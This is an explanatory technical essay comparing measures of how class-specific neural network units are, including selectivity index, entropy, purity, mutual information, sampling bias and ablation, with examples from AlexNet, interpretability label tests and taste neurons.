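| Perfect detector: mutual information | 0.47 bits | 0.081 bits | 0.011 bits |
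| Perfect detector: KL selectivity | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits | 10.0 bits |

Adding classes that do not activate the five-class unit makes it look more specific, by both the selectivity index and normalised entropy. With ten classes, its selectivity index is well below that of the unit that is ten times as active on one class as on any other. With 1,000 classes, its index is the higher of the two, although neither unit's response to any class has changed. A unit in AlexNet, which sorts images into 1,000 classes, can therefore have a high selectivity index even if it responds equally to several classes.

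Normalised entropy has a different weakness because weak responses to many classes can hide a strong preference for one. The second unit's mean on its preferred class is always ten times its mean on any other. The preferred class accounts for 53% of the unit's activity with ten classes but only 1% with 1,000, where normalised entropy barely distinguishes the unit from one with no preference. This is misleading for someone looking for the unit's strongest preference, but someone who wants to infer the class from the unit's activity would be right to trust it.

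*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that many other scores are also unreliable for rare concepts. It tested 18 scores for how well a concept describes a unit. One test deleted half of a correct concept's labels at random, and the other added random false labels until the concept had twice as many. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Only five did: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that have both the concept and a high activation, divided by the number that have either). In simulations, all but one of the scores fell when false labels were added to concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, but many barely changed when the concepts were rarer.

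One of the scores that failed is the difference between a unit's mean activation on inputs with the concept and its mean on all other inputs. With equal classes, this is the numerator of the selectivity index. Suppose one input in 1,000 contains the concept and a unit has an activation of 1 on exactly those inputs. If half the concept's labels are removed, the mean on labelled inputs is still 1 and the mean on the rest is 0.0005, so the score falls only from 1 to 0.9995. The selectivity index would fall from 1 to 0.999.

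With C equally common classes, the perfect detector's mutual information is the entropy of a two-way split between 1/C and the rest. It falls as C grows because a class that makes up, say, 0.1% of the data contributes little to the total uncertainty. The detector's KL selectivity is log C, because the chance of the unit being on rises from 1/C overall to 1 within its class. Amjad and colleagues point out that their labelled mutual information, which uses only whether an input belongs to one particular class, also tends to fall as classes are added, while KL selectivity does not. Dividing mutual information by log C makes the fall steeper, and the perfect detector's score drops from 0.14 with 10 classes to 0.001 with 1,000. Dividing labelled mutual information by the entropy of that yes-or-no label works better and gives the perfect detector a score of 1 for any number of classes.

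### Effective numbers of classes

Instead of normalising, one can convert each unit's entropy into an effective number of classes (2 to the power of the entropy in bits), which is 5 for the five-class unit in every dataset. In *Entropy and diversity*, Jost (2006) argues for this conversion in ecology, where the categories are species. A community of sixteen equally common species is intuitively twice as diverse as one of eight. Their entropies are 4 and 3 bits, but their effective numbers are 16 and 8. Splitting every category into two equal halves always doubles the effective number and adds 1 bit to the entropy.

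Ratios of entropies are hard to read as proportions. Jost imagines two bird communities that share no species, each with 50 equally common ones. Each community contains half of the combined diversity, but the ratio of its entropy to that of the two together is 0.85. Normalised class entropy has the same defect because it is also a ratio of entropies. A unit equally active on half of the classes and inactive on the rest scores 0.70 with ten classes, 0.85 with a hundred and 0.90 with a thousand. Dividing the effective number of classes by the total number gives 0.5 in all three cases.

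Effective numbers also put entropy and purity on the same scale. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, use a family of effective numbers with a parameter q that sets how much rare categories count. At q = 0 the result is the number of categories with any activity, at q = 1 it is the exponential of the entropy, and at infinite q it is one divided by the largest share, or 1/purity. For the earlier unit C, with class means of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the three values are 4, 2.9 and 1.6. Unit B, with means of 4, 4, 0 and 0, has a value of 2 at every q, so C has the higher value at q = 0 and q = 1 but the lower value at infinite q.

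A layer's average score depends on whether entropies are converted to effective numbers before or after averaging. Two units with effective numbers of 1 and 9 have a mean of 5, but averaging their entropies first and then converting gives 3. Jost argues for converting last because entropies, unlike effective numbers, combine consistently.

The conversion does not make scores comparable across datasets with different numbers of classes. The unit that is ten times as active on one class has effective numbers of 5.7, 88 and 986 in the three datasets, and dividing these by C gives 0.57, 0.88 and 0.99. The most direct solution is to score both networks on the same classes. Taking a random ten classes from a thousand would equalise the count, but 99% of such samples would omit the class on which this unit is most active, and the unit would then look completely unselective.

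### Fine and coarse labels

The number of classes is partly a matter of how finely people label the images. Entropy obeys a grouping rule. If the classes fall into groups and group g has a total share P(g), then

class entropy = entropy of the group shares + Σ P(g) × (entropy within group g)

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes, 100 of them dog breeds, and a unit is equally active on every breed and silent on all other classes. Its entropy is log 100, and its normalised entropy is log 100 / log 1,000, or 0.67. All of this entropy comes from counting the breeds as separate classes, so merging them into one class lowers the score to zero. A unit equally active on 100 unrelated classes would also score 0.67, but merging the dog breeds would barely change its score.

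Merging classes cannot raise a unit's class entropy, because it removes the entropy within the merged group, which is never negative. It cannot lower purity either, so coarser labels can improve these scores but never worsen them. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on cats and dogs but not on bears, monkeys or flamingos. The fraction of its active inputs that are pets is 1, but so is the fraction that are animals. This fraction, on which purity is based, was the only score that failed their false-label test at every level of rarity.

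Normalised entropy can rise or fall when classes merge, because merging also lowers the maximum entropy it is divided by. If a unit is equally active on five classes out of 1,000 and silent on the rest, merging the 995 silent classes into one "other" class leaves the entropy at log 5 but raises the normalised score from 0.23 to 0.90. Mutual information cannot rise when classes merge. Amjad and colleagues prove a related result for KL selectivity, that no group of classes has a larger divergence than the highest-scoring single class.

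When a unit has some background activity, its score after merging the dog breeds into one class also depends on how they are merged. Suppose its mean activation is 1 on each of the 100 breeds and 0.01 on each of the other 900 classes, which gives a normalised entropy of 0.73. Adding up the breeds' shares gives the merged dog class 92% of the activity and a normalised entropy of 0.12. Relabelling the images as "dog" and recalculating the class means instead gives dogs a mean of 1, against a combined 9 for the other classes. The dog class then has a 10% share, and the normalised entropy is 0.95.

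So merging the breeds can make the same unit look much more or much less specific. The first calculation still weights each breed as a full class, while the second weights all dogs together as one class. Class averaging removes the effect of how many images each class has, but not the effect of how many classes the labellers split one kind of thing into. Entropies over languages likewise change with the set of languages compared.

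Leinster and Cobbold take similarity into account directly, noting that standard diversity measures treat six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Their formula needs a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of categories. At q = 1, the effective number is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln sᵢ), where sᵢ = Σ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between categories i and j, so sᵢ is the average similarity of category i to the activity as a whole. If every category resembles only itself, the measure reduces to the ordinary effective number.

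The dog unit's score depends heavily on the chosen similarities. Its effective number of classes is 100 if every pair of breeds has a similarity of 0, but falls to 9.2 with a similarity of 0.1, to 2.0 with 0.5 and to 1.1 with 0.9. Somebody has to choose the similarity matrix, and one based on label meanings may not suit a unit that responds to texture. The standard deviation of label numbers, which Lim and colleagues report alongside label entropy, is a cruder version of the same idea. It would penalise a unit for responding to two similar things at opposite ends of the list of labels.

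### Estimates from small samples

So far the class shares have been exact. In practice they come from a limited number of inputs, and chance differences between classes look like specificity. Let p be the true shares and p̂ the shares observed in N independent draws. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, writes the error of the estimated entropy as

Ĥ − H = Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ) log pᵢ − D(p̂‖p)

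The first term averages to zero. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so subtracting it makes the estimate too low on average unless all the activity really belongs to one class. When N is large, the divergence is about half of a chi-squared statistic whose average is (C − 1)/N. The bias is therefore about

−(C − 1) / (2N) nats

where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms and C counts only classes with a true share above zero. With ten classes and N = 1,000, the bias is a negligible −0.0045 nats. With 1,000 classes and the same N, the approximation gives −0.50 nats, and Paninski's more accurate formula gives −0.57 when the true shares are equal.

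For scores based on whether a unit is on or off, N is the number of inputs that activate the unit, which can be far smaller than the dataset. The next table gives scores, all based on activation frequencies, for units that respond at random regardless of label in a dataset of 1,000 classes with 50 images each. With unlimited data, these units would have a normalised entropy of 1, a purity of 0.001 and a selectivity index of 0.

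| Images that activate the unit | Normalised entropy | Purity | Selectivity index | Lowest possible normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.008 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0 |

Rarely active units look class-specific by chance. The selectivity index is especially prone to this because it uses the highest of 1,000 class means. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of images and each class has 50 images. A typical class then has either no active images or one, but some class usually has four. The unit's activation rate for that class is 8%, against an average of 1%, which gives an index of 0.78. If one network has sparser activity than another, its units will tend to score as more class-specific even when neither network has learned anything about the classes.

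The scores in the last column have a different cause. A unit active on 10% of the images must respond to at least 100 of the 1,000 classes, because each class contains only 0.1% of the images. Such a unit cannot score below 0.67, so comparing it with a unit active on 0.1% of images is unfair even without sampling error.

Scores from the strongest images have the same bias, but it is more severe. The entropy of 60 images is at most log 60, so with 1,000 classes the normalised entropy is at most log 60 / log 1,000, or 0.59. A random unit scores very close to this limit because nearly all of its 60 images belong to different classes. A reader who expects unselective units to score near 1 could mistake 0.59 for moderate specificity. Purity is too high for the same reason. The random unit's true purity is 1/1,000, but 60 images can't give a value below 1/60, and about five times out of six at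 least two of them share a class, which raises the value to 1/30 or more.

Mutual information usually errs upwards. It equals H(Y) + H(T) − H(Y,T), and the last entropy has the most categories and so the largest bias. With b bins for the activation, combining the three biases gives

(b − 1)(C − 1) / (2N) nats

where N is now the number of images in the dataset. For an on/off unit with 1,000 classes and 50,000 images, that is 0.014 bits. The perfect one-class detector has a mutual information of only 0.011 bits, so a unit that is on for a random half of the images would, on average, appear more informative.

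Paninski warns that the bias can also be downward, because it depends on which combinations of class and activation can occur. With the perfect detector, for example, each class occurs with only one state of the unit, and the bias is very slightly negative. Amjad and colleagues assumed that they had many more images than classes. For their handwritten digits, with ten classes and about 12,000 validation images, the bias is only about 0.0005 bits.

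Estimates of class information can become less reliable as the activity is described in finer detail. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) estimates how much the complete on/off pattern of a network's neurons reveals about the class. There are so many possible patterns that nearly every input may have its own. Each pattern then identifies its input, and therefore its label, so the estimate approaches the full entropy of the labels even if the network has learned nothing. The paper suggests reporting the number of distinct patterns divided by the number of inputs as a warning sign. It compared four standard bias corrections and found that none repaired the estimates when this ratio was close to 1.

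### Bias-corrected estimators

The simplest correction, named after Miller and Madow, adds the expected bias back. Its size depends on whether the formula counts all classes or only those observed in the sample. For the random unit with 60 top images, the uncorrected estimate is about 4.05 nats, while the true entropy is 6.91. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) gives the version that counts only observed classes. With about 58 observed classes, this version adds 0.48 nats and raises normalised entropy from 0.59 to 0.66. Using all 1,000 classes adds 8.3 nats and gives an impossible score of 1.79.

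Paninski shows that this limit is general. When there are far fewer observations than categories, the Miller–Madow correction removes only about half a nat of bias. The jackknife, which recalculates the entropy with each observation left out in turn, removes about one nat. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that the uncorrected estimate becomes accurate only if the number of observations grows much faster than the number of categories. A fixed number of observations per category is not enough, even with the Miller–Madow correction.

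Other estimators are designed to account for classes missing from the sample. Chao and Shen's method uses the number of classes seen exactly once to estimate how much of the distribution the sample covers. With 60 images and 1,000 classes, this estimate depends on the few classes that appear more than once. If two classes appear twice and the rest once, the method gives a normalised entropy of 0.98, very close to the true value for a random unit. If only one class appears twice, it gives 1.08, and if three do, 0.92. This variation makes the method of little use for ranking individual units, even if it is right on average.

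Another common approach is to add a small pseudo-count to every class, but *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* warns that a poor choice of pseudo-count can do more harm than no correction. Suppose all 60 images come from one class. Adding 1 to each of the 1,000 classes reduces that class's share from 100% to 6% (61 out of 1,060) and raises the normalised entropy from 0 to 0.97, so a perfectly pure unit looks almost random.

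The method of Nemenman and colleagues averages over many pseudo-counts, weighted so that no value of the entropy is strongly favoured in advance. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compared this method with five other estimators on word frequencies in five languages. The Nemenman method was usually the best with 10,000 or more observations, but Horvitz–Thompson was usually better with 1,000 or fewer.

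They then repeated an earlier analysis of the relationship between the grammatical gender of nouns and the adjectives people use with them. Replacing the uncorrected estimate with the method of Nemenman and colleagues reduced the normalised mutual information by roughly half, from 20.0% to 11.4% in Italian and from 20.5% to 10.5% in Spanish. The relationship remained statistically significant in five of seven languages. Word data have many rare categories, much like activations spread over 1,000 classes, so an effect of this size is plausible for units too.

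*The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) introduces an estimator that always has less bias than the uncorrected one, and shows that adding the Miller–Madow term for observed categories is a first approximation to it. But all these methods assume that the observations are independent draws from the distribution of interest. A unit's 60 strongest images are selected for their high activation, so even a perfect correction would describe only the strongest responses. Oikarinen and colleagues found that such selection can also undermine an otherwise reliable score. Correlation passed their false-label test on 99.9% of units with ordinary sampling, but on only 60% when half of the sample came from the most strongly activating inputs.

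### Shuffled labels

A more general check is to keep the activations fixed, shuffle the labels among the inputs and recalculate the score. Repeating this many times shows what scores to expect if the unit had no relation to the labels. The shuffled data have the same class sizes, number of classes and activation frequency as the real data, so this null baseline includes the biases they cause. For the unit with 60 top images, the baseline would be about 0.59, and only a score clearly below that would be evidence of specificity.

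Shuffling also makes the choice of estimator matter less when deciding whether a relationship exists, because any bias affects the real and shuffled scores alike. Arora and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles in a second replication, which measured how similarly ten European languages assign gender to nouns. They found the same pairs of languages significant whichever estimator they used, although the estimated sizes of the relationships differed.

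Subtracting the baseline from the score still gives a biased estimate, because the bias depends on how specific the unit is. A perfect detector active on the 50 images of one class has an entropy of zero and needs no correction, but its shuffled baseline is 0.56. The baseline is also lower for rarely active units, so two units the same distance below their baselines can differ in specificity.

A statistically significant score does not imply a strong class preference. With 1,000 classes of 1,300 images each, a unit active on 11% of the images in half the classes and 9% in the other half would easily pass a significance test, although its normalised entropy is 0.999. Some units will also pass by chance. In a layer of 1,000 units with no class preference, about 50 would pass a test at the 5% level. More will pass if the inputs are frames from the same videos or words from the same documents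 and the baseline shuffles them one by one. Neighbouring inputs tend to share both a label and an activation, so this baseline underestimates how much scores vary by chance. Shuffling whole videos or documents is safer.

A network can also memorise the labels of its training images. Shuffling labels after training does not reveal this, because the units have already adapted to the original labels. In *Modeling Information Flow Through Deep Neural Networks*, Chaddad, Pedersoli and colleagues (2017) shuffled the labels on brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, then trained their network again. The entropy of the filter outputs, which is a different quantity from class entropy, no longer distinguished the two groups. A similar test of class entropy should use images that the network has not seen in training, because units that have memorised random labels could otherwise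 appear class-specific.

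## Different scores applied to the same units

Two scores can disagree for many units in a trained network, as well as for hypothetical ones. In one layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, Gale and colleagues found 1,487 units with a class selectivity index above 0.9. Only 14 units in that layer had a purity above 0.9, measured on the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly.

### Several scores on AlexNet

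Gale and colleagues ran ImageNet photographs through a trained AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. They compared top-60 purity (which they call precision), the class selectivity index, maximum informedness and other scores on units from three layers. The strictest was localist selectivity, which requires every image of one class to activate the unit more than any image of any other class, and no unit came close to meeting it.

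The counts of 1,487 and 14 come from fc7, a layer of 4,096 units near the output. The gap is partly due to how the scores are calculated. A selectivity index of 0.9 means that the highest class mean is 19 times the average of the others. With 999 other classes, the favourite class can still account for as little as 1.9% of the unit's class distribution. A unit with half its activity in one class would score 0.998. For a given share of activity, the index rises with the number of classes. A cut-off of 0.9 is therefore lenient for the index, but for top-60 purity it requires at least 55 of the 60 images to be from the same class.

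The two scores can also disagree for reasons other than the cut-offs. Leavitt and Morcos describe a unit that responds only to ten images of cats. Its selectivity index is 1, but they give its precision as 0.11. All other images tie at zero activation, so the rest of the images counted as its strongest are chosen arbitrarily, and in a dataset with ten classes about a tenth of them are cats.

The scores can also disagree in the other direction, with high purity and a low selectivity index. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on 60 of 1,241 butterfly photographs and 5 on every other image. Its top-60 purity is 1, but its mean activation is 5.24 for butterflies and 5 for everything else, so its selectivity index is 0.02. Top-60 purity depends only on the 60 strongest responses, while the index depends on averages, which a few strong responses may barely change.

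### A unit for Monarch butterflies

Of the 60 images that activate unit fc6.1199 most strongly, in the layer before fc7, 59 are Monarch butterflies, a purity of 0.98. Gale and colleagues still doubt that the unit is a Monarch detector, because the other 1,182 Monarchs in the dataset all fall below the top-60 threshold, and lowering the threshold to include them also lets in a great many other images.

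The low recall in the first of these objections mainly reflects how little of a class top-60 purity covers, so it is weaker evidence about the unit than it seems. A threshold that admits 60 images can include at most 60 of the 1,241 Monarchs, so even a perfect detector would have a recall of only 4.8% at that threshold.

A lower threshold gives a better test. The unit's maximum informedness is high, at 0.91. Informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate, which is the fraction of images from other classes that exceed the threshold. So at 0.91, the unit detects at least 91% of the Monarchs and responds to at most 9% of the other images.

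Gale and colleagues nevertheless stress that over 99% of the images above this threshold are not Monarchs. They call this share the false-alarm rate, although many people use that term for the false-positive rate. Their figure is slightly too high to fit with the informedness. At most 9% of the 720,295 other images can exceed the threshold, which is about 65,000, and the false-positive rate reaches 9% only if all 1,241 Monarchs exceed it too. The share of other images is then 98.1%. The difference hardly affects their argument, but it does give the worst case that the informedness allows:

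| Threshold | Monarchs above it | Other images above it | Purity | Recall | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 images | 59 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Best informedness, worst case | 1,241 | about 65,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.91 |

The same unit can have a purity of 0.98 or 0.02, depending on the threshold. Much of the fall comes from the rarity of Monarchs, which make up 0.17% of the images. A unit that detected every Monarch and responded to only 1% of other images would have about 7,200 false positives, or 85% of the images above its threshold. Monarchs would be in the majority only if the false-positive rate were below about 0.17%. If the dataset had as many Monarchs as other images, at least 92% of the images above fc6.1199's best threshold would be Monarchs, with no change in the unit.

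The share of false alarms therefore depends on both the unit and the dataset. Recall and the false-positive rate come closer to describing the unit alone, and by those measures it is good but far from perfect. A false-positive rate near 9% would be a real weakness, because it amounts to 65,000 images, as many as 90 average classes contain here. Similar species can't explain most of these false alarms, because ImageNet's five other butterfly classes have about 1,300 training images each and would together account for at most a tenth.

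The choice of images may also have made the unit look more selective than it is. Gale and colleagues left out misclassified images, and a unit can contribute to a misclassification by failing to respond to its class or by responding to the wrong one. AlexNet also classifies monarchs unusually well, so about 95% of the monarch images were kept, compared with 56% of ImageNet as a whole.

Whether fc6.1199 is a detector depends on what "detector" means. If the label "Monarch butterfly" is meant to describe whatever activates the unit, it will usually be wrong, and the base rate matters for that use. Gale and colleagues conclude from results like this that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They reach the same conclusion for units in two other image networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, including some that earlier work had described as detectors of objects such as buses.

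There is a good case for calling fc6.1199 a Monarch detector in a weaker sense. A strong activation is nearly conclusive evidence of a Monarch, and a moderate one makes a Monarch at least ten times as likely. Later layers can also combine evidence from several units. If three units each detected every Monarch, had a false-positive rate of 9% and made independent mistakes, all three would be active on only 0.07% of the other images, or about 525. Most of the images that activated all three would then be Monarchs. Real units make correlated mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller, but a network can classify butterflies well even if no single unit does.

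I think "detector" in this weaker sense is a fair description of the unit, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the unit responds only to butterflies.

### Recognisable features that miss their own inputs

Gale and colleagues also generated pictures that activate a unit as strongly as possible, and asked people whether the pictures showed a familiar object. Participants usually recognised an object in the pictures for output units, but much less often in those for hidden units.

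This is evidence that few hidden units have an obvious object as their preferred input, but it has the same limitation as top-60 purity. A generated picture shows only what activates a unit most strongly. Even a clear picture of a butterfly would not show whether the unit also responds moderately to 65,000 other photographs, or how many butterflies it misses. An unrecognisable picture is also weak evidence that a unit has no preferred object, since the program may find patterns that activate the unit but never occur in photographs.

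Recall has also become a concern for sparse autoencoders. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) discusses a failure called feature absorption. An autoencoder might have one feature for mathematics and a more specific one for algebra. Because training favors using few features at a time, the mathematics feature may not activate on texts about algebra, leaving the algebra feature to represent them. If every text that does activate the mathematics feature is about mathematics, the feature's purity is 1, even though it misses algebra.

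Other misses have less to do with meaning. A TopK autoencoder allows only a fixed number of features, k, to be active for each input. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) notes that a feature can drop out because competing features narrowly outrank it, even if the evidence for it remains. Such a feature may look coherent on its strongest examples but fail to activate on a paraphrase of one of them. Purity computed from the strongest examples would not detect this, because the paraphrase would not be among them.

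### Tests that alter the labels

When scores disagree, two label tests from Oikarinen and colleagues help determine which ones to trust. The missing-labels test deletes labels from a correct concept, which makes it too narrow, and the extra-labels test adds false labels, which makes it too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 existing evaluation methods share a common form. Each method compares a list of the unit's activations on every input with a list recording whether the concept is present. The methods differ in the score they calculate from these lists, where the concept labels come from, which inputs they use, and whether they use whole inputs or parts such as pixels and words. The common form made it possible to change the score while holding the rest fixed.

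The experiments covered eight settings, with units from image classifiers, bird-recognition models and two sizes of the language model GPT-2. The correct concept was known for output units, since one for "goldfish" should respond to goldfish. For hidden units, Oikarinen and colleagues used the label that best matched the unit's strongest 0.5% of activations. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in both tests. It also had to pass a simulated version with perfect units.

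Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity, so their "recall" is what Gale and colleagues call precision, and vice versa. In the table, purity is the share of the unit's highly activating inputs that have the concept, and recall is the share of inputs with the concept that highly activate the unit.

| Score | Units whose score fell with missing labels | Units whose score fell with extra labels |
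|---|---|---|
| Purity | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Informedness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Purity never fell when the concept became too broad. Adding labels can't reduce the number of active inputs that have the concept, so a score computed only from active inputs can't get worse. Recall doesn't reliably fall when the concept becomes too narrow, because deleting labels at random leaves it the same on average. It falls for about half the units by chance. Intersection over union and correlation are two of the five scores that passed.

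The failure of informedness is more surprising, because it combines recall with specificity and so appears to cover both kinds of error. It fails because the class is rare. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 1,241 Monarchs in Gale and colleagues' dataset, and half of the Monarch labels are then removed. The 620 or so unlabeled Monarchs now count as false alarms, but the dataset has over 720,000 images without the label, so the false-positive rate is only 0.09%. Informedness falls only from 1 to 0.999, so it barely distinguishes "Monarch butterflies" from "a random half of Monarch butterflies" as a description of the unit.

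Intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5 in the same example. It leaves out images that have neither the label nor a high activation, so a large number of them can't dilute the errors. For the real unit fc6.1199, it is 0.05 at the top-60 threshold because of missed Monarchs, and 0.02 in the worst case at the threshold with the best informedness because of false alarms.

This also helps to explain the argument over fc6.1199. Gale and colleagues prefer signal-detection scores to purity and the selectivity index, but the unit's informedness of 0.91 doesn't reveal the tens of thousands of false alarms they object to. They had to report the share of false alarms separately, because one score from this family isn't enough for a rare class.

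In a second evaluation, Oikarinen and colleagues took units with known functions, paired every unit with every candidate concept, and measured how well each score ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives nearly 0. Across ten settings, correlation had the highest average, 0.88, and purity averaged 0.67.

The average combines very different results for purity. With the 1,000 output units of a vision transformer and ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the candidates, purity scored 0.999, about the same as correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories and matching units. Purity fell to 0.08, while correlation scored 0.94. As with their neuron that responds only to pets, purity doesn't distinguish the right description from a broader one such as "animals".

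### What carries over to purity and entropy

Purity's failure in these tests also applies to top-image purity, which is the same calculation with the best-scoring class chosen as the concept. The failure matters most when the labels form a hierarchy, or when someone infers from "60 terriers" that the unit detects terriers. When the classes don't overlap, purity can still identify the class that activates a unit most strongly, as the score of 0.999 shows, but it can't show that the unit responds to most images in that class.

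Oikarinen and colleagues did not test class entropy, and their tests don't fit it exactly, because it describes how a unit's activity is spread over all the classes and does not take a proposed concept as an input. But similar changes to the labels would not always affect it. If 1,241 random images from other classes are moved into the Monarch class, the perfect Monarch unit's mean for Monarchs halves, and its mean for every other class is still zero. Its class entropy therefore stays at 0, and both its purity in the class distribution and its selectivity index stay at 1, although half the class is now wrongly labelled.

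By contrast, relabelling a random half of the Monarchs as a new class raises the entropy from 0 to 1 bit and lowers the purity to 0.5. So for a perfect unit, class entropy and purity both change when a class is too narrow but not when it is too broad. Mutual information does the opposite. With 1,000 classes of equal size, the false labels would lower it from 0.0114 to 0.0094 bits, but splitting the Monarchs at random would leave it at 0.0114, because the class would still determine whether the unit is active.

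Cosine similarity passed both label tests, but adding 1 to all the activations in a bird-recognition model cut its score in the second evaluation from 0.90 to 0.04. None of the other scores changed. Oikarinen and colleagues count this against cosine similarity because the next layer can cancel an added constant by adjusting its biases. Class entropy and purity computed from class means also change when a constant is added, so the objection applies to them too. It doesn't apply to top-image purity, because adding a constant doesn't change which images activate a unit most strongly.

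Oikarinen and colleagues present passing the tests as a minimum requirement for a score, not as proof that the score is good. Most of the units with known functions were output units, which may differ from hidden units. The framework also covers only what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the network's output. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the framework lacks a rigorous theory, and supplies bounds on how well a match between a unit and a concept generalizes to new data.

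Practice has only partly changed. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which assigns text labels to neurons, reports correlation alongside mean activation and AUC, the probability that a picture generated from the label activates the neuron more than a random picture does. It acknowledges that mean activation doesn't measure specificity, since a neuron may respond strongly to many prompts. AUC used this way failed the missing-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues think this failure is tolerable with generated pictures, because some of the random pictures will contain the concept without being labelled for it, but they advise against relying on AUC alone.

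Purity remains in use partly because it takes less labeling. It requires labels only for the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, whereas recall requires labels for inputs that hardly activate it, most of which won't contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues know of no study with human raters that used a score that passes both tests. They suggest measuring purity with human raters and recall with generated images, then combining the two in an F1-score.

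### Breadth of tuning in taste neurons

Neuroscientists used entropy to describe selective cells long before anyone applied it to units in image networks. In 1979, Smith and Travers proposed it as a measure of "breadth of tuning" for neurons that respond to taste. Their formula is normalised class entropy, with tastes as the classes.

Jarvie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Satb2 neurons in the parabrachial nucleus mediate taste perception*, recorded 54 neurons in the brainstems of three mice while the animals drank water and sweet, bitter, sour, salty and umami solutions. They calculated the entropy of each neuron's responses and its noise-to-signal ratio, the response to the second-best stimulus divided by the response to the best. Both scores are meant to be higher for broadly tuned neurons. The mean entropy was 0.81 and the mean ratio was 0.60. The correlation between the two scores was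 only 0.50, so either one accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

The two scores will sometimes disagree because the ratio depends only on the two strongest responses, while entropy also rises with weak responses spread over many stimuli. A neuron that responds equally to two of six stimuli and not at all to the others has a ratio of 1, the highest possible, but an entropy of only 0.39. A neuron that responds to one stimulus with a strength of 1 and to each of the other five with 0.4 has a ratio of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.95.

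Breadth also depends on how strong the stimuli are. In *Breadth of tuning in taste afferent neurons varies with stimulus strength*, Wu, Dvoryanchikov and colleagues (2015) recorded from the mouse sensory neurons that carry taste signals towards the brain. With weak solutions of five tastes, mean entropy was 0.12 and 28% of neurons responded to more than one taste. With stronger solutions and a different sample of neurons, the figures were 0.23 and 51%.

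Wu and colleagues also tested the same neurons at low and high concentrations, since separate samples might have differed by chance. Of the 41 neurons that responded at both, 35 were more broadly tuned at the high concentration. Part of this change may come from the threshold for counting a response, which was three standard deviations above the baseline noise. A neuron's smaller responses to a weak solution could fall below that threshold, making it look like a specialist.

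The broader tuning did not seem to make tastes harder to tell apart. Wu and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in which animals distinguish tastes better at higher concentrations, where the entropy of individual neurons is higher. They conclude that the brain probably identifies a taste from the pattern of activity across many neurons, which would let it use neurons that respond to several tastes.

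## Removing units to test whether the scores track their role

Scores computed from activations describe when a unit responds, but not how much the network's performance depends on it. Ablation tests this directly by fixing the unit's activation at a constant and measuring how much accuracy falls or the loss (the error that training minimises) rises. If networks rely more on class-specific units than on others, removing those units should reduce performance more.

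### Single and cumulative ablation

Single ablation removes one unit, so it tests whether the trained network depends on that unit when all the others are available. If the removal does little damage, the unit may do nothing, or other units may do the same job. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all.

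Cumulative ablation removes units one after another without restoring any. If a score sets the order, the natural comparison is random order. The score picks out units that the network relies on if removing low scorers first does less damage than random removal, and removing high scorers first does more. This method can expose backup units that ablating one unit at a time misses, because it eventually removes all of the interchangeable units. However, it measures the damage from removing a whole set of units, not from removing each one.

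The constant used to replace a unit's activation also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean activation hurt a CIFAR-10 network more than fixing them at zero. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. In their networks, the less harmful constant depended on the activation function, the training method and the order of removal. Both groups mostly used zero.

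Removing a unit by setting it to zero changes nothing for images on which it was already zero. Removing a ReLU unit that is active only for cats can therefore affect only the cat images, so with n equally common classes it can lower overall accuracy by at most 1/n. That is 10 percentage points with ten classes but 0.1 points with a thousand. A unit that is active for every class has no such limit, so class-specific units can look unimportant when judged by overall accuracy, even if removing them greatly lowers accuracy on their own class.

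### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues removed single units from three networks: a fully connected network with two hidden layers for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They compared each unit's class selectivity index with the damage from removing it, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if two orderings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite.

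The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

These results also apply to purity in the class distribution, because it ranks the live units of these networks in the same order as the selectivity index. Class entropy can rank them differently, so its correlation with damage could also differ.

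Most of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In all three networks, removing a unit from an early layer tended to do more damage than removing one from a late layer.

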